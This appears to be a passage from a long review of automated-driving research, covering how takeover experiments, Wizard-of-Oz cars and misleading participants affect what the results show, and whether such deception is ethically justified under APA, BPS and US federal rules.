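Drivers stopped paying attention in many other experiments, including Pipkorn's study of Volvo employees on public roads, but the assessors had several unusual reasons to stay alert. An experimenter sat beside them and asked them to say what they were thinking about the drive. They also knew from the information sheet that they were in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle. One attributed his alertness to his profession, and another said that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less.

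The drivers also had little chance to relax. Sessions lasted 73 minutes on average, and across all of them there were 84 takeover episodes that began with a request, or about one every seven minutes. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that when requests come this often, it may be easier to keep watching than to keep switching attention. If so, drivers could be more attentive with a system that needs them to take over every few minutes than with one that needs them once a month, which would be another example of Bainbridge's irony.

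The evidence for watchfulness came mostly from what the assessors said. The researchers used a language model to find themes in the transcripts and checked the quotations against the recordings, but they did not report how much time the assessors spent looking at the road. The study shows that permission to look away doesn't make everyone inattentive, but the laboratory findings may still hold for ordinary drivers. A better test would follow them for months in a car that rarely prompts them for help.

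### Which results carry over

Comparisons between groups in a test are usually safer to apply to the road than the values themselves, because much of what makes a test artificial affects both groups. At AstaZero, some supervising drivers hit the balloon car, but nobody who had received a takeover request did. Both groups drove on the same test track, so the artificial setting alone is unlikely to explain the difference. It is reasonable to expect timely requests to prevent crashes on real roads too, but not to prevent all of them.

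A comparison can still mislead if the artificial setting affects one condition more than the other. For example, an observer who keeps everyone alert could hide the benefit of an attention reminder, because the drivers without reminders would be watching the road anyway. Finding no difference in a test is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour on the road than finding a large difference.

Even if the 28% crash rate at AstaZero is valid, it shouldn't be used to estimate the number of crashes on the road, because nobody knows how often drivers meet such hazards. Suppose that 100,000 people used supervised automation, and that each met one critical cut-out a year that their car failed to handle. If 28% of them crashed, there would be 28,000 crashes a year, more than ten times as many as Tesla reported in four and a half years. Tesla's reports are incomplete and cover only fairly serious crashes,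 and such hazards may be much rarer than one per driver a year.

If young, sober drivers who expect a takeover request can't respond within a certain time budget, that budget is almost certainly too short for the public, but a budget that is long enough for all of them may still be too short for the public.

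## Ways of misleading participants and what each achieves

How well a result applies to real driving also depends on what participants believe about the test. *Deception* leads them to believe something false about the study. In *incomplete disclosure*, researchers withhold a fact but say nothing false, for example by not telling a driver that a bag will appear after half an hour. In *willing suspension of disbelief*, participants know about the pretence and agree to act as if it were real.

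The wording of the instructions isn't always enough to distinguish deception from incomplete disclosure. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), people cycled past a car whose driver sometimes wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat. In the first session, the researchers didn't mention a self-driving car, but the costume's only purpose was to make cyclists see an empty seat. In the second session, the researchers falsely told them that the car was sometimes in automated mode. Both sessions count as deception under the definition used here because the researchers did something to create a false belief. Hiding when a hazard will occur doesn't, because it leaves drivers with whatever they already expected.

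### Keeping the hazard secret

Researchers can vary how much they hide about a hazard. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, the researchers told simulator drivers to brake as soon as they saw a pedestrian, and concealed only the timing of the pedestrians' appearance. Because drivers given that instruction don't have to decide whether to leave the braking to the car, the experiment can measure how well they notice pedestrians, but not whether they would have relied on the automation. Researchers hid more from the drivers at AstaZero, who knew that an object in the lane was possible, but not that one was planned.

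*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) describes a test at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute that also kept a planned emergency secret. The 96 participants supervised a modified Infiniti Q50 for about 45 minutes on public roads. They then supervised it at 40 mph (64 km/h) on a closed test road, where they sometimes texted or watched a video. On the seventh of twelve runs, either the car drifted over the edge of its lane or the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a slower one.

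The researchers then debriefed the drivers, asked whether they wanted to continue, and truthfully assured them that no other surprise was planned. All 96 continued, but the assurance did not restore their earlier state of mind, and they drove differently. The odds that a driver's hands were off the wheel most of the time fell by about half. During the video task, the share of time spent looking away from the road fell by 8 percentage points.

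Secrecy removes the anticipation that probably helped the Leeds drivers to correct every steering failure. But it also leaves participants to guess the purpose of an odd event. Several of the Virginia drivers saw the slower vehicle and didn't brake because they wanted to "see what the car would do". The Infiniti's adaptive cruise control could slow for that vehicle, so waiting wasn't necessarily foolish, but someone driving their own car to work might have been less willing to wait and see.

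Researchers usually check whether the deception worked by asking drivers afterwards, as the Iowa team did. By then the drivers have encountered the hazard, so some may claim they expected it. Others may not want to admit that they guessed.

### A person in place of the automation

A Wizard-of-Oz vehicle misleads participants about who is driving. In Volvo's study on public roads, participants in the front could see the head and shoulders of the person driving from the back seat, but not the second steering wheel and pedals. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore deceived participants with a cover story, presenting the person who did all the driving as a safety measure.

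The story stops participants from acting as if they were being chauffeured, but gives them a new reason to relax. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have looked away for so long partly because they felt safer with a second driver on board. As in the Virginia test with the cardboard box, they may have been relying on that person as well as on the automation.

In the Volvo study, participants drove the manual laps alone but had the hidden driver and a test leader with them on the automated laps. Having two other people in the car may also explain some of the difference in attention between manual and automated driving, though a watching test leader would more likely make people look at the road than away from it.

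Pipkorn and colleagues don't report asking whether participants believed the cover story. All 30 worked for Volvo Cars. None was directly involved in developing automated driving, but some may have heard of cars with a second set of controls. The long glances away from the road show that many felt safe, but a participant who had guessed the truth could have felt safe too.

In Stanford's Real Road Autonomous Driving Simulation (RRADS), researchers hid the driver behind a partition but told participants in the consent form that a licensed driver would be operating the car at all times. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Testing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Suspension of Disbelief*, eight of the 35 participants still believed that the car was driving itself. The researchers hadn't intended this and began to suspect it only when they watched the videos after the study.

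The ethics board had approved RRADS as a suspension-of-disbelief study rather than a deception study. That describes what the researchers did, but the eight believers weren't playing along, because they didn't know the setup was a pretense. Disclosure doesn't guarantee that participants understand, since people often don't read consent forms closely. If the researchers had asked each participant before the ride who would be driving, they could have corrected the mistake or at least measured it.

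*The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020) used a partition to hide the driver and set out to make passengers think the service was real. Passengers could change the driving mode by tablet or voice, and a remote control room then telephoned the instruction to the driver. In a survey after the ride, all the passengers said they had believed the car was fully autonomous. The deception worked much better than in RRADS, which suggests that what people hear beforehand matters at least as much as whether they can see the driver. But asking people directly whether they believed it may encourage them to say yes, especially if they don't want to seem difficult.

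Participants can detect a hidden operator from small clues. *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023) describes a robot whose hidden operators typed commands on a keyboard. Interviews with pilot participants revealed that they connected the clicks with the robot's movements, and adding random clicks didn't fool them. The researchers then made a nearly silent rubber remote control that fitted in a pocket, and pretended to be busy or bored while using it. After that, none of the participants suspected an operator.

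Even if participants never detect the wizard, the wizard may not behave like the system being imitated. Scheiter, Fahmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Initial Evaluation of an Assisting Display Concept for Driving Wizards*, point out that the driver has to behave like an automated vehicle, but that they knew of no detailed quantitative description of how one drives. If the wizard brakes more smoothly than the real product would, participants base their trust on braking that the product won't deliver. In *Lessons from Oz* (2019), a study of in-car voice assistants, a professional actor played the computer and was told to answer every request, without the apologies that real assistants give when they don't understand. This kept the conversation going, but it gave participants an unusually capable assistant.

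Researchers can mislead participants about what a car's automation is doing even when the automation is real. The Virginia Infiniti could steer itself, but when it drifted out of its lane, the safety driver was steering it from the back with a wheel hidden under a cover. Participants knew this person was there but not why. Nobody had told them anything false, but they had every reason to think the drift was a fault in the automation. By the test applied to the seat costume, this was deception, although it lasted only a few seconds and the researchers explained it immediately afterwards.

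Researchers can also disclose the pretence in full. In *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, they told people in simulated automated vehicles that the vehicle would record their attempts to take over but would not respond. This method shows when people want to intervene, without requiring them to believe anything false. It can't show whether they would succeed, and some may not bother to use a control that does nothing.

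### The same car under two descriptions

Researchers who study overtrust often want to examine a mistaken belief about the car. Singer and Jenness gave one system two invented names in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a study by the research company Westat for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They randomly assigned 90 people to learn about it as "DriveAssist" or "AutonoDrive" from a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road. The car was a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free supervised system, and the researchers had covered its logos.

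The DriveAssist version emphasised the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive version emphasised what the car could do. Neither version contained false safety information or left out anything important. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. In the road demonstration, the AutonoDrive instructor lifted his hands dramatically from the wheel and personally vouched for the system.

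After this training, all but two of the 90 people correctly said they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described. Participants then used the system for about 31 miles on a quiet motorway.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, first sampled stretch | 61% of the time | 81% |
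| Hands away from the wheel, all four stretches | 77% of the time | 88% |
| Feet away from the pedals, all four stretches | 54% of the time | 70% |
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to vehicles alongside | 84% of drivers | 44% |
| Thought the name oversold the system | 11% of drivers | 42% |

Driving the car didn't correct the AutonoDrive group's overconfidence. After the drive, the groups differed on only three of the eight collision situations, because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident. They had seen the car perform well for half an hour and had met almost nothing that could reveal its limits. Many people recognised that the name was misleading (last row of the table), yet the group as a whole still overestimated the system.

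The effect on takeovers is less certain. Near the turning point, the car reached the edge of its mapped area and handed back control without advance notice. 23% of the AutonoDrive drivers took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist drivers. However, the researchers found no significant effect with their planned cutoff of four seconds (p = 0.22). A researcher in the passenger seat told slow drivers to take over, which cut short the longest delays. Singer and Jenness suggest that some drivers may have been waiting for the researcher to speak. Low sun may also have made the handover less surprising, because the system handed back control at other places too, more often as the sun got lower during the autumn.

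Russell and colleagues gave drivers some descriptions of the car that were outright false. They told half their drivers that the Infiniti would centre itself in the lane and need help only rarely, and the other half that they would probably have to intervene. They also gave each half two versions of the car. One steered well, and the other wandered between the lane markings because the researchers had added a regular disturbance to its camera signal. The description was therefore false in two of the four combinations.

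Drivers who had heard the more favourable description had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time on public roads, whichever car they had. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 9.3, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Drivers never took their hands off the wheel in 63 of this group's 144 video samples and 66 of the other group's 144, and this similarity is another reason to treat the estimate cautiously. The description made no significant difference to how long drivers took to resolve the emergency or to their trust ratings.

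Expectations may still affect how drivers respond to emergencies. Participants had used the real system for about an hour before the surprise and could have discovered that the description was wrong. Trust ratings also didn't differ significantly between the descriptions, so the training may never have created very different beliefs. Singer and Jenness checked this better by asking people before the drive what they expected the car to do in specific situations. The answers showed that the two versions had changed people's beliefs.

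Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) found a clearer effect in an emergency. Forty people drove the same simulated car with conditional automation for 17 minutes, after an introduction meant either to raise or to lower their trust. When they had to take over, the high-trust group took 1.15 s longer on average to do so. Six people in that group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size, all six crashes would fall in the same group by chance about 2% of the time.

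The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether praising the car caused crashes or warning people prevented them. Accounts of the results also conflict for two situations in which taking over was optional. The high-trust group had higher odds of overruling the car according to the paper's abstract, but intervened less according to Singer and Jenness's summary. Their summary fits the rest of the results better. The crashes are stronger evidence than either account, and stronger than the AstaZero trust ratings, because the researchers set participants' beliefs about the car in advance.

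False information also introduces a bias once people discover it. Singer and Jenness cite a simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems in which 51 people read about adaptive cruise control and then used it on three drives over six weeks. One group's description left out the system's problems. Their trust started high but fell over the drives and ended lower than any other group's. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people using an automated target-recognition system likewise trusted it less if nobody had told them how it tended to err (p = 0.040). A researcher who doesn't disclose a system's faults may measure disappointment with the description as well as trust in the system.

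### False purposes and false stakes

Drivers who know exactly what a study is about may try to do well at it. The Munich cube test and the French experiment with the ball both used cover stories for this reason. At AstaZero, the researchers told participants that the study was about their experience of autonomous driving. This was true but left out part of the purpose, so it was closer to incomplete disclosure than a cover story.

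A false purpose hides which behaviour the study is measuring, but it also draws drivers' attention to something else. At AstaZero, a driver who thought the researchers wanted to know how the ride felt might have sat back and let the car drive, and the cover story would then have made the passivity they were measuring more likely. A broad description such as "how people drive with automation" avoids this problem better than a detailed cover story. Before revealing the real purpose, researchers can check by asking drivers what they thought the study was about.

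Some researchers mislead people about the stakes instead. For *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), a team at Purdue University promised simulator drivers, who earned about $20 for an hour, another $5 for finishing without a crash or traffic violation, then paid it to everyone. The promise had the same benefits and drawbacks as docking pay for crashes, except that nobody lost money. Actually paying by performance would create the same incentive without deception, though drivers who crashed would get less.

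### Whether drivers need to be fooled

Researchers need to keep a hazard secret to measure a surprised reaction, but they can do this without saying anything false. They don't need false descriptions to study overtrust either. Singer and Jenness changed both beliefs and behaviour with accurate information, while the false descriptions in the Virginia test had weaker effects. It is less clear whether the driver must believe that the car is driving itself.

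The Stanford team reported that its data seemed the same whether or not people believed the automation was real. But only eight people believed it, and comparing them with the other 27 would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.1 standard deviations. The believers had also selected themselves, perhaps by not reading the form, so they may have differed from the others in more than belief. All 35 were passengers, so they had no chance to show whether they would override the car.

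In *Only Trust a Hidden Wizard*, Kotsios, Asteriou and Wintersberger (2024) tested the question more directly, with pedestrians instead of drivers. Participants in a laboratory decided when to cross in front of a remote-controlled vehicle. In one condition they attended only to the vehicle, which seemed to drive itself. In the other they could see the person with the remote control, and the researchers asked them to imagine that the vehicle was automated. Crossing behaviour and ratings of trust, acceptance and user experience were similar in the two conditions.

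However, Kotsios and colleagues warn that results need careful interpretation when participants know about the wizard and the researchers simulate system errors, which are the cases that matter most for scripted hazards. Someone who sees a person steer a car towards an obstacle may assume that the person is doing it deliberately or will stop in time. A driver who knows that a professional is at the wheel also has little reason to supervise, whereas a pedestrian can wait for the vehicle to pass whoever controls it.

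Excluding drivers who doubted the pretence doesn't reliably correct the results. Suppose that 20 of the 76 AstaZero drivers had seen through it and that two of them had crashed. Leaving them out would raise the crash rate from 28% to 34%. The new rate would be right if doubt had made those 20 more careful, but too high if they were just observant people who noticed both the second steering wheel and the bag.

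Researchers studying supervised automation can often use a car with real automation, which avoids misleading participants about who is driving. The Westat team could still surprise drivers because it knew where Super Cruise's map ended, and so roughly where the system would hand back control. Wiggerich's study used a Tesla and a staged obstacle, also without a wizard, though researchers have less control over how a real system responds.

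A direct test would repeat the AstaZero hazard and tell a randomly chosen half of the drivers that a person was driving. By the earlier calculation, 129 drivers per group would be enough to detect a halving of the crash rate. Showing that disclosure makes little difference would take about 345 per group, which would give an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of more than ten percentage points if the true crash rate were 28% in both groups. The total of about 690 drivers is nine times the number who met the obstacle in the original experiments.

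## Whether misleading participants is justified

An experiment of that size would leave about 345 people with a false belief about who was driving their car. Misleading participants is common in psychology. Clarke's 1999 philosophy paper, *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, cites a survey of four leading social psychology journals in which 58% of the studies from 1959 to 1979 involved some form of deception. But a common practice can still be wrong, and a person at the wheel of a moving car risks more harm than one filling in a questionnaire.

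### The rules

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's (APA) code of ethics allows researchers to deceive participants only if the study's significant scientific, educational or practical value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. Researchers may not deceive anyone about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data. Standard 8.08 covers debriefing, in which researchers tell participants about the study's nature and results and take reasonable steps to correct any false beliefs.

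The flexible deadline lets researchers who stage hazards wait until the last driver has encountered the rubbish bag before explaining it, so that nobody warns a colleague. But the first driver may then spend months believing that a real automated car drove straight at an obstacle.

The APA used to be stricter about distress. Clarke quotes the 1992 code, which barred psychologists from deceiving people about anything significant that would affect their willingness to take part, including discomfort and unpleasant emotional experiences. Many drivers find a staged emergency unpleasant, so hiding one could easily have broken that rule. Under the current wording, researchers may hide one unless they expect it to cause severe distress.

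*May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent?* (Pols, 2016) reports that the British Psychological Society (BPS) took a similar position, and describes both organisations' stance on deception as "no, unless". The BPS also required an ethics review and a plan for managing risk and relieving harm. It held that an experiment should not have taken place if participants would be angry or distressed to learn of the deception. Researchers can't be sure of that reaction in advance, but they can describe the whole plan to people similar to the participants and ask how they would feel.

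In the United States, research that the federal government conducts, funds or regulates must follow the Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Researchers who want to mislead participants have two routes, one of which is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". These are brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have lasting effects, and the researcher must have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. If a study deceives participants about its nature or purpose, they must first agree to being unaware or misled. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, explains that an ethics review would add little protection in such cases, because the risk is low and the prior agreement respects people's autonomy. A simulator drive might qualify, but some drivers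 would find it embarrassing to sit and watch the car hit a bag.

The other route is to ask an ethics board (an institutional review board in the US) to approve a consent process that omits or alters some of the usual information. The board must find that the research involves no more than minimal risk, that it could not practicably be done without the change, and that the change won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also give participants more information afterwards.

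Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Whether a staged hazard meets this standard is a matter of judgement. People drive every day and occasionally swerve to avoid things, and a soft obstacle on an empty track is less dangerous than a hard one on a public road. But the definition covers discomfort as well as injury, and running over a pedestrian, even an animated one, may be more distressing than what most people meet in daily life.

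Whether a study can go ahead may depend on this judgement. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, guidance from a university in Virginia, bars both practices when the risk is more than minimal, so a board there that judged the bag to be above that threshold could not let researchers hide it. The guidance also counts it as deception if researchers don't tell people that they are being randomly assigned to groups, though under the definitions used here that is only incomplete disclosure. Since boards may use the words differently, researchers should describe exactly what they plan to hide.

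The APA is revising its code. The first draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would allow deception if researchers could not achieve the value of the research without it, but drops the requirement that this value be significant. Read literally, it would allow deception in a trivial study if there were no other way to do the study. The draft keeps participants' right to withdraw their data and the ban on deception that could foreseeably cause pain or severe distress.

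According to APA (2025), the draft attracted more than 2,650 comments, and in August 2025 the task force expected to finish reviewing them by early 2026 and then publish a new draft for comment. APA's *February 2026 Council Meeting Highlights* (2026) list no vote on the code by the association's governing council. APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* advertised a session on the "current draft" for August 2026, and in mid-October the APA comment portal had no invitation to comment on a new draft. The existing standards therefore still seem to apply in December 2026.

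### An argument with four premises

Both organisations' rules reflect a familiar argument for deception, which for a scripted hazard goes roughly like this:

1. The study will produce valuable knowledge.
2. Researchers can't get that knowledge without misleading people.
3. The harm to participants is small.
4. Participants would have agreed if they had known, and the debriefing gives them back their choice.

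The first three premises amount to a comparison of harms and benefits. Clarke objects that someone could accept that a study does more good than harm and still not want to take part. If researchers deceive that person, they override a refusal they would have received had they been honest. The first three premises are therefore not enough, and the fourth has to answer this objection.

**Value.** Clarke also complains that social scientists tend to assert the importance of their own research, and that the benefits go mostly to them and to science while the burdens fall on participants. The second complaint applies less to tests of automated cars, because participants also use the roads and so share in any improvement in safety. The results can also be surprising enough to matter, as when the Volvo drivers crashed despite a class, reminders and a clear view of the obstacle.

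Misleading drivers would be hard to justify in a study that adds little to earlier ones, such as another takeover experiment with a slightly different distracting task. Repeating a hazard exactly is much more useful because researchers can pool the results. Pooling matters because a study with 30 drivers per group can easily miss even a halving of the crash rate. An ethics board could reasonably ask researchers to publish the full script and each driver's result.

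Whether deception is justified also depends on who benefits from the research. Pols points out that the APA and BPS rules don't specify who should benefit, or how the rules apply when researchers work for a private company. He argues that most theories of justice would require that the people who bear the burdens either share the benefits or receive compensation. Participants share the benefit with everyone else if a carmaker fixes a fault and publishes what it learned, but the company gets most of the benefit if it keeps a high crash rate secret.

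Researchers can't surprise people without hiding the hazard, but they can admit that they are hiding something. Before the drive, they could tell participants that the full explanation must wait until afterwards, that something may startle them, and that some of what they hear about the car or the study may be untrue. A driver who then agrees to take part has consented to being surprised and misled.

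The notice would make an obstacle somewhat less surprising. Suppose it raises a driver's estimate of the chance of meeting one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. By the formula given earlier, the surprise falls from about 10 bits to 5.6, compared with 1 bit for a second bag. These figures are invented, but a vague notice should reduce surprise much less than repeating the event does, because the notice could also refer to many other things, such as a detour, a noisy passenger or a fault in the display.

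The notice's effect on how drivers behave is harder to predict. It might make them more watchful, in which case a high crash rate would be even more worrying. Or they might guess that the bag is part of the study and wait to see what happens, as several of the Virginia drivers did with the slower vehicle. They might also doubt true statements, such as that they are responsible for braking, so the researchers should promise that all the safety instructions are true.

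The second premise is weakest for false descriptions of the car, since Singer and Jenness produced overconfidence without them.

### Distress

The third premise is that the harm is small. Physical injury is easier to control than distress, at least on a test track with soft obstacles and a safety driver. A hazard has to be convincing to be worth staging, and a convincing collision with a pedestrian can be upsetting.

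The University of Iowa team that built the 18 pedestrian hazards took several precautions against this. None of the pedestrians who stepped into the road was a child, and the simulator did not model the impact. Afterwards, the researchers reassured drivers that they could hardly have been expected to avoid the crashes. This reassurance needs careful wording, because by the earlier calculation an alert driver could have avoided most of them. Researchers can truthfully tell drivers that the event was designed to be hard to avoid and that other people crashed too, which is probably comforting. But telling them that nobody could have avoided it may give them a new false belief in the same conversation that is meant to correct the first.

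Some crashes are unavoidable. In the most urgent of Jurecki and colleagues' runs, most drivers would have reached the dummies before starting to slow down. These drivers knew that dummies would appear, so they were probably not very upset. It would be much harder to justify putting an unsuspecting driver through an unavoidable crash with a lifelike pedestrian. It would also be nearly useless for studying automation, because people would crash whether or not they had been relying on the car.

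For milder hazards, the evidence suggests most people cope well. All 96 drivers in the Virginia lane-drift and slow-vehicle test agreed to continue after learning about the surprise. If they were a random sample of drivers, probably fewer than about 3% of all drivers would want to stop after such a test. However, some may have agreed out of politeness. Self-reports can also miss physical reactions, as they did with Stephenson and colleagues' pod passengers.

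A pilot study could easily miss a small share of people who are badly affected. Suppose that 2% of drivers would find a staged collision seriously distressing. A pilot with 20 drivers would have only a one in three chance of including any of them, while a full study with 258 drivers would include about five.

Psychologists have disagreed about how much responsibility researchers have for fragile participants. The psychologist Alan Elms, whom Clarke discusses, defended deception and held that the main danger to a typical participant was boredom. Elms accepted that a few fragile people might suffer lasting distress, but thought a well-run experiment was unlikely to affect them more than an emotional film or a disappointing job interview. Clarke answers that researchers are responsible for the suffering they cause, even if something else might have upset the same person just as much. He adds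 that short-term distress counts too. That seems right, though a brief shock that a driver soon laughs about shouldn't count for much.

Researchers can screen out the people most at risk. William & Mary requires them to set entry criteria that exclude, before consent, people who might refuse if they knew the study's real purpose. For a pedestrian hazard, that could mean anyone who has been in a serious crash or lost a relative in one. Asking about this alone would hint at the hazard, but researchers could include the question in a longer form about health, motion sickness and driving history.

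### Whether participants would agree

The fourth premise has two parts, that participants would have agreed and that debriefing restores their choice. To find out whether people would agree, researchers can show the full plan to members of the group they want to study. Clarke calls this *anticipated consent*, and objects that autonomy means deciding for yourself. Some unusual people are also likely to react in ways their peers can't predict. If 95 out of 100 people say they would happily take part, that is good evidence that most people would accept the study, but it doesn't give researchers permission from the other five.

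Debriefing comes too late to obtain that permission. A driver who would have refused to take part can withdraw their data, but they have already been frightened. Withdrawals can also bias the results, because the drivers who did worst have the most reason to withdraw. If 5 of the 21 AstaZero drivers who crashed had withdrawn their data, and none of the others had, the crash rate would have fallen from 28% to 23%. Researchers should honour such requests but report how many they received.

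At William & Mary, a debriefing must explain the study's true purpose, what the researchers withheld or falsified, and why they needed to do so. It must also give participants a chance to ask questions and tell them how to withdraw their data. Researchers may also ask participants not to tell others, so those running a scripted hazard could do that instead of delaying the explanation.

But explaining the deception afterward may not undo its effects. Clarke reads the evidence as showing that debriefing eases discomfort but does not fully reverse the bad feelings of people who learn something unwelcome about themselves and tend to take it badly. A participant who watched the car hit the bag without touching the wheel has learned something of that kind. Clarke adds that some participants don't clearly separate the debriefing from the experiment, and that others stop trusting the researcher.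 A participant who has just heard that a person was driving the "automated" car with a hidden steering wheel could reasonably wonder whether the explanation is also part of the test.

The most dangerous misunderstanding would be about the participant's own car. A driver who learns that a person was steering and chose not to brake for the bag may conclude that a real automated car would have stopped, and may then trust their own car more than before. The debriefing therefore has to make clear that, although the automation in the test was fake, cars on sale can also fail to respond to an object in the lane.

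Other drivers may come away trusting their own car less. In Mishler's simulator experiment, trust in a car that had failed still hadn't recovered three drives later. Less trust may be an improvement for someone who trusted their car too much, but it could also lead a driver to switch off a useful warning system. None of the tests described so far checked how drivers used their own cars afterwards, so it is unclear how common either reaction is or how long it lasts. Researchers could start to find out cheaply by phoning participants a month later.

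Clarke proposes *indirect consent*. People often make sensible decisions without knowing the details, as when they buy an unfamiliar food because they trust the agency that regulates it. Similarly, a participant could ask someone who knows them well, whom Clarke calls Aunt Mabel, to hear the whole plan from the researchers. If she thinks taking part would be good for them on balance, she can advise them to do so without revealing the deception. The participant can then make their own decision on good grounds without knowing what will happen.

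Because not everyone has a suitable aunt, Clarke suggests that an institution could instead advise which types of people should stay away. He argues that ethics committees currently tend to decide on participants' behalf, and proposes that they advise people and let them decide for themselves. For the bag, the advice might be that the drive includes a harmless surprise and suits most people, but not those with a heart condition or bad memories of a crash.

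This has some advantages over a simple agreement to be misled, because an independent person who knows the secret has checked that it is reasonable. But a university committee isn't fully independent of the university's researchers, as Clarke recognises. Written advice also helps only people who take it in, and some participants in Stanford's RRADS study evidently did not. It would be better to give the advice aloud and ask people to repeat it in their own words.

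By these standards, researchers can justify hiding a bag from participants on a test track, provided they have agreed to be surprised and the study is likely to teach us something. A hidden driver needs a stronger justification, because it isn't yet clear how much believing in the automation changes what participants do. False claims about what a car can do are the hardest to defend, since they are rarely necessary and participants might act on them later in real traffic.

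### Bystanders

On public roads, researchers may also mislead people who never agreed to take part in the study. Other road users may think that a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle is driving itself, particularly if its driver is disguised as a car seat. They will be gone before anyone can debrief them.

Clarke would not allow this, because he sees no realistic way to get the public's indirect consent. He concludes that researchers should move such studies into the laboratory or not do them. But his main example of deceiving the public is a fake emergency, such as a staged heart attack, in which passers-by may become frightened or rush to help. Thinking for a few seconds that a passing car has no driver is a much smaller imposition. By the standard that Pols takes from an introductory guide by McLeod, research on uninformed people is acceptable if it does nothing to them that couldn't happen in real life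 and puts them at no greater risk. A fake driverless car easily meets the first condition in a city that has driverless taxis.

The second condition is harder to meet. A pedestrian who sees an apparently empty driver's seat might hesitate in the road, or step out because they expect a robot to stop. The driver hidden in the costume must be able to see well enough to respond, and must drive at least as carefully as anyone else. Staging a hazard in traffic would clearly not meet this condition, which supports Streubel's rule that such events belong on test tracks.

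Misleading only the driver can also put bystanders at risk, which an ethics board would miss if it considered only the participants. Russell and colleagues falsely told some drivers that the wandering version of their Infiniti would rarely need help, then sent them onto public roads in it. A safety driver could step in, so the added danger was probably slight. But the false description may have encouraged some drivers to take their hands off the wheel, and people in the next lane had not agreed to that risk.

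### Employees and company tests

Carmakers often recruit their own staff, as in the Volvo and BMW experiments. This is convenient because employees can keep a prototype secret and already have access to the track. But employees may find it hard to refuse, or worry about who will see the video of them hitting the bag. Under standard 8.04, psychologists who study their own subordinates must protect them from adverse consequences of declining or withdrawing. The new APA draft would more generally require psychologists to make reasonable efforts to address the harmful effects of power differences.

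Managers should therefore not recruit their own employees, or learn which of them refused, withdrew or crashed. Deception adds a further difficulty, because employees who feel tricked still have to work for the company and trust it after the study ends, whereas a member of the public can avoid that laboratory in future.

Some company tests may need no ethics review. HHS's regulations cover research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, so a carmaker that tests its own car with its own money may fall outside them. The regulations also define research as work meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that stages a failure for 20 drivers just to check whether its new system passes could argue that it isn't doing research. State and foreign laws may still apply, and the company may have its own review board.

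Academics who publish a simulator study may face closer scrutiny than engineers who surprise 20 employees with a real obstacle and file the results. The APA draft would reduce this difference slightly by requiring psychologists who work outside any institution or funding agency to follow standards comparable to those for reviewed studies. But it would not apply to engineers, who run many of these tests. Regulators could do more by accepting evidence from human testing only if an independent board had approved the test beforehand.

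### From the experiment to the showroom

De Winter and colleagues argue that if a takeover is too dangerous for researchers to test on people in a real car, carmakers shouldn't sell a car that requires the public to do it. The argument is appealing because it seems absurd to protect a few dozen volunteers from something that thousands of customers will face without a safety driver.

The best reply is that an experiment and a sale involve different risks. Experimenters expose every participant to the dangerous event, whereas an owner may rarely encounter it. No ethics board would let researchers burst a tyre at 120 km/h on a busy motorway, but people don't see that as a reason to stop selling cars. Owners also get years of use from the car, while participants get little beyond their payment.

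Suppose that one urgent takeover in 10,000 ends in a serious injury. An experiment in which 300 drivers each faced one takeover would have about a 3% chance of seriously injuring someone, and a board would probably refuse it. If 100,000 owners each faced such a takeover once in ten years, there would be about one serious injury a year, and the car could still be safer overall if its automation prevented two others a year. But if each owner faced such a takeover every week, there would be about 520 serious injuries a year.

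The reply therefore works only for rare events. It also works better for a burst tyre than for a takeover, because tyres burst by accident, whereas the carmaker decides when the car will hand over control and how much warning it will give. De Winter and colleagues' argument is strongest when an urgent takeover is part of the car's normal operation.

It is also too generous to treat buying a car as consent to its risks. Ford's manual did not specifically mention the limitation that mattered in the two BlueCruise crashes, and the three people who died were all in other cars. They had not bought the system, agreed to its terms or benefited from it.

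A weaker version of the argument holds despite these objections. An ethics board may refuse to allow a takeover test in traffic but approve it on a track with a balloon car, so a company can nearly always test a dangerous situation before selling its system. It should then compare the result with people driving the same car without the automation. In the Volvo tests, 8 of the 30 supervising drivers who met the balloon car hit it, compared with none of the 15 using adaptive cruise control. Chance alone would put all eight crashes in the supervised group about 3% of the time. Drivers weren't randomly assigned, so the comparison isn't decisive. But a carmaker that got such a result and still wanted to sell its system would need good evidence that owners rarely meet such obstacles or that the automation prevents more harm elsewhere.
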